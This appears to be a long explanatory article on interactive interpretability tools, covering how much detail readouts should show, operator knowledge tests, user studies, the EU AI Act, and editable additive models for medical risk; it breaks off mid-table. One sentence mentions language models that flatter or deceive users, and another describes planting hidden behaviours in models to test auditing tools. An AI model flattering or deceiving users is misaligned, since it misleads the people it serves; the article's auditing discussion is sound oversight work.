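# Interactive tools for understanding trained AI models: how much to show, to whom, and how to test it

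## What these tools do and why the amount of detail matters

An interactive interpretability tool is software that lets a person question, inspect or change a trained AI model to learn how it works. A simple example is a chart of a house-price model with a slider for floor area, where the predicted price changes as the user moves the slider. Other tools work on the internals of the large language models that run chatbots. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which the user types "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the model completes it with "Rome". The user then drags in a piece of the model's internal state from a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and this one piece is enough to change the answer to "Paris". A readout is whatever such a tool shows a person, which may be numbers, graphs, words or examples.

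A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and training sets the numbers inside it, called parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. One parameter multiplies age and another multiplies schooling, so anyone can see how each input affects the prediction. A deep neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and none of them corresponds to a single input. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right name for such a network, because researchers can see all the parameters and understand the arithmetic. But researchers lack a way to connect those numbers to anything a person cares about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

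A network also produces new numbers each time it runs. An activation, which PatchLens users can drag around, is the list of these numbers at one layer (one stage of the computation) and one position in the text.

It is hard to tell from a network's outputs alone how it reached them. Developers design only the training process and almost never understand what the network learns from it, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks. They mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would score well on a test set full of photos of fishermen holding their catch.

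*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate on the hospital records, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment and died less often. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment, these patients would have received less of it. Testing the model on the old records could not have revealed this danger.

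Chatbots show even less of how they produce an answer. The user sees one block of finished text, but Lincroft and colleagues describe a process that computes a prediction at every position of the input and runs the model again for every token (a word or part of a word). Another review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), similarly argues that examining outputs after the fact cannot settle why a model flatters or deceives its users.

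### What a person may want from a readout

People often want to predict what a model will do with a case nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. A doctor using a diagnostic system may only want to catch its error about the patient in the room. An engineer who has already found an error needs to know which part of the model to change to correct it. A scientist may care about the model only as a source of knowledge about the world. Researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters.

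*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes the last purpose, understanding a phenomenon, from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. A person can understand the phenomenon without following the computation, as long as there is evidence that the model's results describe it. The pneumonia model shows why that evidence matters. Someone reading it to learn medicine would wrongly conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, while someone checking it for errors would see the same readout as a reason to keep the model out of the emergency room.

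No single amount of understanding is enough for everybody. Zhu and colleagues hold that adequacy depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose. They add that an explanation's truth does not depend on these, so an explanation can satisfy its reader and still be false.

### Glass-box models and explanations after the fact

A person can read the structure of a glass-box model directly, without a separate explanation tool. Examples include a short list of rules and an additive model, which makes its prediction by adding up a separate contribution from each input. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of three rules based on age and number of past crimes. They predict whether a person will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system in American courts that uses more than 130 factors. However,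 Lipton observes that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The alternative is to leave a complex model as it is and explain it afterwards. One way is to score how much each input contributed to a prediction. Another is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and show that instead. Rudin objects that a surrogate can never match the original everywhere, because then the original would be unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misrepresents it on the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

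A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without working the same way. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and makes no explicit use of race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the model does not contain. Rudin recommends using a glass-box model from the start. That advice is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Nobody can reduce a modern chatbot to three rules, so its users must rely on explanations produced after the fact.

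A readout can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model scored a particular loan application as risky, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as how it treats income and debt across all applications. A person who has read ten local explanations may still be unable to predict how the model will score an eleventh application.

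### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness describe how far a readout departs from the model. Soundness is the extent to which an explanation's statements are true of the model, and completeness is how much of the model the explanation covers. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed both terms from formal logic for an experiment with a music recommender, describing them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth".

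*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses a model that predicts the price of a New York apartment from eight inputs, including floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Suppose a tool shows a surrogate whose only rule is that apartments above a certain size are expensive and the rest are cheap. The surrogate is less sound than the model's own formula, because the model applies no such rule and weighs all eight inputs. If the tool instead lists three of the inputs with their true weights, the list is sound but less complete, because everything in it is correct but five inputs are missing. Designers can set soundness and completeness independently, as Kulesza and colleagues stress, but a reader who sees only the display will have trouble telling which one the designers have reduced.

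In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refer to soundness as correctness and note that others call it faithfulness or fidelity. It concerns only whether an explanation is true of the model, so "Asthma lowers the risk" was a sound account of the pneumonia model.

"Feature" has two meanings. In work on predictive models, it means an input variable, such as floor area. In work on the inside of neural networks, it means a pattern of activations that represents something, such as a city or a tone of voice.

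### Who the operator is

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that asking whether a system is interpretable makes no sense without asking to whom. They sort the people around a machine-learning system into six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs directly. Executors use those outputs to make decisions, and decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles.

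In Tomsett and colleagues' loan example, the employee who deals with the applicant is the operator. The executors are the senior staff who set the rules for the decision, the applicant is the decision-subject, earlier applicants are data-subjects, and a financial regulator may be the examiner. These people want different and sometimes opposed things. The applicant would like to know what would lower the risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who knows this will game the system. The roles are not always clear. When a system recommends a medical treatment, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the doctor or the patient is the executor.

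Here "operator" has a broader sense than in their scheme. It means anyone who uses a tool to understand or supervise a model, whatever their training. The regulator who opens a readout of the loan model is an operator while doing so, as are the engineer who debugs it and an applicant who looks up why they were refused.

The broad sense matters because the tools for looking inside language models are mostly designed for researchers, and Sharkey and colleagues think far more people could use them. An auditor who can only test behaviour may never try the rare input that leads to serious harm, but one who can probe the network directly has a better chance of finding the fault. For end users, the review points to proposals for a dashboard that shows, during a chat, which internal features are influencing the answers, and that could warn when a safety-relevant one becomes active. Both are arguments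 about what such tools might do, and experiments are needed to find out whether auditors and end users work better with them.

### How to tell whether a readout has helped

In a simulation task, a person predicts what the model will output. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a plotted curve, using highlights that varied in how correctly they marked the part of the curve behind the decision. In an error-detection task, a person has to notice when the model is wrong on a given case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's price was much too high, and measured how far people's own estimates deviated from that price. The two abilities are separate, because a person can predict a model's answer exactly without noticing that it is wrong.

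Calibration is how well a person's confidence in their understanding matches their measured understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a language model's answers to yes/no questions, first without and then with the model's own explanation of an earlier answer, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. The explanations made the predictions more accurate. But people can still overestimate how well they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. Asking people how well they understood is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. In the study by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

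Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the Task Load Index, a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. It combines a person's ratings on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and effort, into one score.

With large networks, the testers themselves may not know what the model is doing. They can work around this with a planted fault, a flaw or hidden behaviour they put into the model on purpose, so that they know what a person with a good tool should find.

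### Two ways to fail

A display gives a false picture of the model if it leaves out too much, and hides what matters if it shows too much. One practitioner in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reported that users often skip long texts "and only read the first sentence". A common response is progressive disclosure, which means showing a summary first and further detail on request. Many readers will see only the summary, so this approach helps only if the summary is sound.

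An explanation's length and its truth vary separately, so the two failures are not ends of a single scale with a safe point somewhere in the middle. Rudin's three rules are short, but they are both sound and complete because they are the entire model. The true list of three inputs out of eight is also short and sound, and it does no harm if the operator knows that five are missing and those five don't affect the answer to the question at hand.

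Longer explanations can still mislead people. A surrogate with a hundred rules still only approximates the model it explains. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the explanations that language models gave for their answers and asked people how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the result concerns how people judge explanations.

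A single display can be both hard to understand and not detailed enough. In the user study in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants made both complaints about a display of a model's full architecture. They also made both about counterfactual explanations, which researchers tend to praise for their brevity because they describe only what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Cutting detail from the first display or adding it to the second would not obviously have helped, because the amount of detail was not the only problem in either case. Completeness still has a drawback with a large model, since each additional true statement takes some of the operator's attention. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people accurate information about a model's workings could make them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

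## Establishing what the operator knows and has to find out

Work on a tool starts with a page of notes about the operator who will use it. The notes should state the decision the operator has to make, what they need to find out from the tool, the time available and the consequences of each kind of mistake. A designer who starts with the display instead can't tell whether a missing detail matters.

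In an invented example, a hospital model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next twelve hours. It takes in the patient's age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and blood test results, and gives the risk as a percentage. A nurse, a physician and a data scientist all use it.

| | Nurse | Physician | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
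| Decision | Call the physician now, or check the patient again in an hour | Start treatment, order more tests or wait | Keep the model in service, retrain it or withdraw it |
| Question for the tool | Can I rely on this score for this patient? | Which findings raised the score, and do they fit what I see? | For which patients does the model go wrong, and why? |
| Time | A minute | Ten minutes | Several days |
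| Cost of missing a real problem | A patient who is getting worse waits for help | Treatment starts too late | The fault affects every later patient |
| Cost of a false alarm | A needless call, and less attention to the next alert | Drugs and an intensive-care bed for someone who needs neither | Weeks of work on a fault that does not exist |

These notes already rule out some displays. A nurse with one minute cannot use a chart of how the model treats blood pressure across all patients, even if the chart is sound. Explanations of single patients' scores would suit the physician, but the data scientist could read hundreds of them without noticing that the model fails on people over eighty. For the nurse, a missed case is much worse than a needless call, so a display that led her to dismiss more high scores could do harm even if it made her right more often overall.

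### From a goal to a question

"Understand the model" is too vague to go in the notes. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) treat understanding and trust as long-term goals that nobody reaches directly. They place seven shorter-term objectives below these goals, including improving a model, acting on its output, justifying that action to others and contesting a decision. They place tasks below the objectives, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or finding out what information the model uses.

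A designer can build a display for a task and then test whether it works, but research papers tend to discuss goals rather than tasks. Of 58 interpretability papers that Suresh and colleagues coded, 26 mentioned building trust in the model, and only five mentioned judging whether a given prediction is reliable, which is what the nurse needs to do.

One person can have several objectives. The physician has to act on the sepsis score and may also have to explain the treatment to the patient or the family. In interviews that Suresh and colleagues cite, doctors wanted to know which clinically relevant inputs a model used so they could understand the prediction and then explain it to patients.

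Suresh and colleagues advise against deriving all this from people's jobs and giving the debugging tools to the data scientist alone. They point out that the roles Tomsett and colleagues propose can put a doctor and a patient in the same category, although the two need different explanations. They also argue that the people who live with a system's errors are often better placed to notice them than its developers. The nurse may be the first to see that the sepsis score jumps whenever a patient comes back from surgery. Her notes should therefore include a way to report a score that looks wrong, even though improving models is not part of her job.

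### Knowledge of machine learning, the subject and the tool

Researchers often divide people into experts and novices without specifying what the experts are expert in. Suresh and colleagues object to placing everyone on one such scale and instead describe knowledge by its type and by what it is about. Formal knowledge is theory learned through long education, instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, and personal knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down. Each type may be about machine learning, the subject that the data describe, or the "milieu", meaning the surroundings in which people use the system, from a hospital ward to the wider society.

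This gives nine combinations, more than most designers will want to assess. For a readout, it is practical to ask what the operator knows about machine learning, the subject and the tool itself, and to add a note on the surroundings. Suresh and colleagues count familiarity with tools as instrumental knowledge rather than as its own category. Tool familiarity deserves a separate line because someone who knows both machine learning and medicine well can still misread an unfamiliar chart.

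Suppose the sepsis model raises its risk estimate whenever a patient's record contains a lactate test, whatever the result. Someone who knows machine learning may welcome the test as a strong input. A physician knows that doctors order this test when they already suspect sepsis, so the estimate partly reflects their suspicion. But the physician will notice this only if they can read the bar chart, and may otherwise take a bar labelled "lactate" to mean that the patient's level is high. The nurse may know, unlike either colleague, that night staff enter readings in batches, so the latest blood pressure in the record can be four hours old.

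People also carry knowledge from one area to another. Suresh and colleagues cite a study in which medical practitioners asked for an introduction to AI but already knew, from other clinical technology, that the output would sometimes be wrong. They could also list cases they would want to try the system on. A designer who recorded them as "AI novices" would have missed what they already knew.

The research covers these kinds of knowledge unevenly. Practical knowledge of machine learning was the most common, appearing in 23 of the 58 papers, followed by formal knowledge of the subject in 19. Only four papers considered people with formal knowledge of the social setting, such as ethicists.

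### Short tests instead of job titles

A job title is a poor guide to what an operator knows. A data scientist may never have opened the tool, and a physician may have a degree in statistics. A designer can learn more by giving operators a test that takes a few minutes.

Multiple-choice questions can measure what people know about machine learning, provided that someone checks who is answering them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) used a published 31-question AI-literacy test to compare novice data scientists, who scored 33% to 66%, with experts, who scored 67% or more. Their first call, on Reddit and LinkedIn, brought in 400 high-scoring responses. But in the interviews, most participants knew much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through university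 newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. They also asked each person to describe their past work, and in rare cases moved someone to the other group based on the answer.

In the first round, people rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire. Almost everyone rated themselves highly, so Naqvi and colleagues dropped the questionnaire.

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) wanted two groups whose AI backgrounds differed as much as possible. They wrote a knowledge test with the teaching staff of a university AI course and set the pass mark after pilot runs. To count as having no AI background, a person also had to report no knowledge of programming or AI and no AI classes. A hospital does not need such extreme groups, but it can also write its questions with people who teach the subject and try the questions out first.

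The best way to test people's subject knowledge is to give them cases without the model. For the sepsis tool, the designer could take six old patient records whose outcomes the hospital knows, and ask the operator which patients and findings would worry them. The data scientist should take this test as well. The answers also show how well each person does unaided, which is the baseline needed to tell later whether the tool helped. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in some studies because they share the same formal knowledge. Students have spent much less time with patients, however, so a test on real cases would help show how well they can stand in.

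Testing tool knowledge requires questions about how to read and use the display. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), participants used a tool that showed why a classifier had flagged online comments as toxic, then answered twelve questions about it. Some questions were about the words' weights, the meaning of the confidence figure and the effect of adjusting a weight, and others were about how the system would classify a comment. Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 5, but these ratings had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014), so they did not show who understood the tool.

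Practice material should not give away the answers. Naqvi and colleagues used income data to teach people each type of chart, then tested them on data about *Titanic* passengers.

### What experts and novices take from the same readout

Naqvi and colleagues' final sample had 12 experts and 11 novices. Each participant thought aloud while exploring a model that predicted whether a *Titanic* passenger survived. The model combined many decision trees, and the explanations of its predictions came from SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about the data and the model.

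The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question, and with 23 people it could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that novices read such charts better. Nor does it support the common assumption that experts need no help. Both groups were very sure of their answers, with novices averaging 5.95 out of 7 for confidence and experts 6.1.

They worked in very different ways. The novices spent more of the session on the tutorial (12.1% against 8.7%), studied the charts closely and went back to them before answering. They also tended to assume that what they saw was true of the data. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive the *Titanic*, when in fact women were, and accepted a prediction because it seemed to fit.

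The experts started from the data and formed hypotheses before they looked at SHAP. They skimmed charts that looked familiar, and many preferred to write their own code. Some stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough. When the output looked biased, several blamed SHAP, although the problem lay in the data or the model. Only two experts distinguished problems with SHAP from problems in the data or model. Blaming SHAP is a serious error for someone whose job is to find faults, because they then treat evidence of a fault as a reason to ignore the tool.

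The study provides little evidence about nurses or physicians. All the participants were data scientists aged 21 to 30, most with a master's degree or doctorate, and the *Titanic* data require no special subject knowledge.

Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no AI background. These groups were much further apart in their knowledge of AI, but similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the learning algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was, but the participants did not know that.

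Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, but they disagreed about the other two. The odds of giving the number robot a higher rank were about 2.15 times as high among the AI students as among the online workers. The students found its output harder to understand than the plain announcements, but judged it more intelligent than the robot that made them. Many thought they could use the numbers to work out why the robot had failed. They could not have done so, because the numbers show which move the algorithm rates highest but not how it came to that rating. Only a small minority worked out that the robot always chose the move with the largest number.

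People without an AI background also put too much faith in the numbers, but for a different reason. One wrote that the robot must be intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. As a group, however, they preferred the plain announcements on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. They liked being able to check that the robot did what it had announced.

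Ehsan and colleagues measured rankings and opinions, so the experiment cannot show who understood the robots better. The popularity of the robot that gave reasons also does not show that its reasons were sound. A separate language model generated them to sound like a person thinking aloud, and all three robots chose their moves in the same way.

In both studies, the experts who made errors had relevant general knowledge but did not know enough about the particular readout in front of them. The AI students knew what one can often do with numbers from an algorithm, and the experienced data scientists knew how models and data go wrong. The data scientist in the hospital therefore needs the test of tool knowledge as much as the nurse does, and a designer should label every number even when the operators are specialists.

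### Whether personality is worth measuring

Two fairly large studies give little reason to tailor explanations to people's personalities. Some researchers have proposed doing so, and personality might change how people read a display if knowledge does.

In the toxic-comment study by Nimmo and colleagues, 149 participants spent up to 20 minutes checking the classifier's decisions. For each comment, the tool listed the ten words that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were linked to how much people engaged with the tool, trusted it and understood it. Only age and openness to new ideas were reliably linked to the understanding score, and participants who were older or more open tended to score lower.

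The effects were modest. Each additional year of age was associated with a score about 0.055 points lower on a 15-point scale, so a thirty-year age difference corresponds to less than two points. Age and the five traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues doubt their result for openness because their ten-item questionnaire measures that trait less reliably than longer questionnaires do.

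Experience with AI made no detectable difference either, but this does not contradict the studies of experts. Nearly all participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the study compared lay people with one another and included too few experienced people to show what effect experience has.

The other study, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), looked at need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In it, 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. Some decided alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and the rest saw the prediction with one of four styles of explanation. Among those who saw explanations, people with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others and reported no less mental effort. Both groups said they had relied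 most on the applicant's details, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's prediction and its stated confidence and accuracy.

The published figures are precise enough to rule out a large difference, which a similar result from a smaller study might not do. They imply that the odds of a correct decision were between 15% lower and 25% higher among people with a high need for cognition than among the rest. The AI's confidence, as shown on the screen, mattered far more. The odds that people followed its prediction were about 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high as when it was low.

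Earlier studies of music recommendation, nutrition advice and tutoring did find differences between people with low and high need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest that these differences may shrink as tasks become more complex, though they tested only one task.

A personality questionnaire is probably not worth the hospital operators' time. Nimmo and colleagues point out that profiling a user is worthwhile only if the person will use the system for long, and that nobody yet knows how to adapt an explanation to a given trait. They recommend looking at larger differences, such as those between data scientists, subject experts and auditors. The finding on age is still a good reason to include older staff in tests of the tool.

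### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of these notes also serve a legal purpose. The 2024 AI Act places special duties on high-risk systems. The sepsis model would probably be one, because the high-risk category includes AI that is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale.

Article 13 requires a provider, such as the company that develops the model, to make the system transparent enough for a deployer, such as the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps the deployer interpret the output.

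Article 14 requires the system to enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations and to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

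None of these articles requires a particular kind of explanation or a competence test. But a hospital that keeps the results of its short knowledge tests would at least have some evidence that the nurse and the physician can interpret the score.

The Act originally set its rules to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Designers should check which date applies to their system.

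## Letting operators question, change and learn from a predictive model

Once the notes list what each operator has to find out, the designer can decide what the tool should let that operator do. The table shows how six basic interactions might work in the sepsis tool.

| Interaction | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The data scientist looks at how the score varies with age across all patients | A pattern that affects many patients, such as scores that drop after eighty |
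| Selecting a case | The physician opens one patient's score | Which findings raised or lowered it |
| Changing an input | The physician lowers the heart rate on the screen from 120 to 90 | How strongly the score depends on that reading |
| Comparing cases | The nurse looks at earlier patients with similar readings | Whether those patients turned out to have sepsis |
| Editing the model | The physician redraws the effect of temperature | How the correction changes other patients' scores |
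| Naming a concept | The data scientist marks examples of patients just back from surgery | Whether the model has picked up something that is not one of its listed inputs |

The result of changing an input is easy to misread. Lowering the heart rate on the screen shows how the model responds, not whether a drug that slows the heart would protect the patient from sepsis.

### Additive models, one curve at a time

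All of this is easiest with an additive model. In its general form, called a generalized additive model, the sum looks like this:

log-odds of death = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learns from the data, and it can bend in any direction. The height of the age curve at 85 is what age contributes for an 85-year-old. The curves and the constant are the whole model, so a display of all of them is sound and complete.

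The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Models of this kind add up log-odds because a sum of percentages could fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the total into a risk.

The table below uses invented numbers for an 85-year-old with pneumonia and asthma. The first column gives the model's original prediction. The other two give the prediction after someone sets the asthma term to zero or redraws it as a positive number.

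| | Original model | Asthma term at zero | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Log-odds | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Risk of death | 21% | 29% | 38% |

The age term stays the same in all three columns, so a person can read or edit one curve on its own. But the effect on risk depends on the patient. For a younger patient with log-odds of −4.4, setting the same asthma term to zero raises the risk only from 1.2% to 1.8%. A curve therefore shows the direction and relative size of an effect, but a reader also needs the patient's total log-odds to work out the change in percentage points.

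### What the curves showed about pneumonia

The negative asthma term comes from the pneumonia case that Lipton retells. In the mid-1990s, a project compared methods for predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. But a different system, which learned readable rules, exposed the misleading pattern that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern arose because asthma patients were sent straight to intensive care.

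The networks had surely learned the same thing from the same records. The researchers could have fixed this, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, for example, and a network could then have recommended sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that gives each input a single weight.

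Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and drew each as a heat map. The complete model fits into 56 charts.

They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, logistic regression 0.843 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 0.846. The differences are small, but they show that a readable model did not have to be less accurate on this problem.

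The new model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its charts showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, adds that nobody knew about the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rule for it. A team that checked the network only for the asthma problem would have missed the chest-pain pattern.

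Some shapes in the charts come from the way hospitals keep records. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 because the data contain no heart rates in that range, so the flat section doesn't show that those rates are equally safe. The records use zero for a rate that was normal or that nobody measured, and 91% of the patients have a zero. Caruana and colleagues suggest adding a histogram to each curve to show how many patients each part is based on.

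Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, and the records show this.

### Editing a curve, and what can go wrong

Setting the asthma term to zero is a quick repair, but it treats asthma patients as having average risk when their risk is much higher without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term as a positive number. Someone with medical knowledge has to estimate that number, because the records contain too few asthma patients who went without the extra treatment.

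*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a browser-based tool that lets a clinician do this without writing code. The clinician selects part of a curve and can then drag it up or down, level it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise steadily.

A physician on the team used the tool on a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, trained on the records of 26,564 children. The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician smoothed the peak away. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked, and so started sepsis treatment too late for it to be counted in the model. The dip could make a child in that range look healthier than they were, so the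 physician levelled it and removed several smaller dips at higher temperatures.

An edit can help one group of patients and harm another without changing the overall accuracy. Women live longer than men, so a change to the curve for very old patients affects more women than men. GAM Changer therefore recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit and can show it for everyone, for the patients in the edited range or for a chosen group. It also shows which other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons for it, and they must confirm every edit before saving the model.

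These checks rely on past records, which is a problem when the records caused the fault. Correcting the asthma term would make the model less accurate on those records, so the accuracy figures can't show whether a clinician has corrected a dangerous pattern or made a mistake.

Removing a faulty term can also leave part of the error in the terms for related inputs. Many asthma patients wheeze or have another lung disease, and the terms for those inputs may keep lowering these patients' scores after someone has removed the asthma term.

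Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media to try GAM Changer. The data scientists found it easy to use and well suited to their work, but their opinions do not show whether patients are safer with an edited model.

### Moving between one case and the whole model

In an additive model, a single case is one point on each curve. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) uses this to connect local and global explanations through three linked views. One view shows the model's curves, another shows how much each input adds to or subtracts from one prediction, and the third is a table of all the data. When a user selects a house in the table, a dot marks its position on each curve. The user can then move along a curve to see how the predicted price would change.

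The tool also puts two cases side by side. In one example, the model predicts similar prices for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620, but for different reasons. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295 to its predicted price. The second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Other inputs offset most of that gap.

Hohman and colleagues watched 12 data scientists at a large technology company use Gamut for about an hour and a half each. All of them used both local and global explanations, often switching between them. Those with the least experience in machine learning tended to use single cases, more experienced people used the curves more, and the most experienced easily combined the two.

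Combining the views sometimes corrected a wrong impression. Data scientists often look only at the few most important inputs, but one participant saw in the chart for a single case that many small contributions added up to a substantial part of the prediction. Having two kinds of view also confused some participants, who at first took the chart of one prediction for a description of the whole model. A designer could reduce this risk by labelling the charts "this patient" and "all patients".

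Participants were also quick to explain what they saw before asking whether it was correct, a habit that Kaur and colleagues later observed in their study of additive-model displays. All 12 participants answered the questions about the models, but everyone had both types of view, so the study can't show that having both led to better answers. No dataset had more than 36 inputs, and Hohman and colleagues expect the charts to become harder to read with more.

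Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, measured how people's answers changed as they saw more charts about a case. Thirty people with a background in data science judged whether a model had made the right prediction about kidney injury for each of 12 hospital patients. They first saw a chart of each input's contribution, then a chart of how the prediction would change with the most important input, and finally two more charts. The share of correct judgments rose from 52% after the first chart to 66% after the last.

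Everyone saw the charts in the same order, so the extra time spent on each patient may account for some of the improvement. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, and the share of these answers fell from 13% to 5%, so part of the gain may come from people deciding on an answer. The participants also worked through a fixed questionnaire and could not choose which chart to open next.

### Checking a prediction against similar cases

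Heartbeat recordings and photographs have no short list of meaningful inputs to draw as curves. An alternative is to show the operator similar cases. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, with a neural network that sorts heartbeats into one normal and three abnormal types. The participants were 11 physicians and three final-year medical students.

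They used three displays. One showed the predicted type and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most. Another showed the most similar heartbeats from the training data and their types. The last added an editor that let people stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and watch the set of similar heartbeats change.

| | Highlights | Similar cases | Similar cases and editor |
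|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

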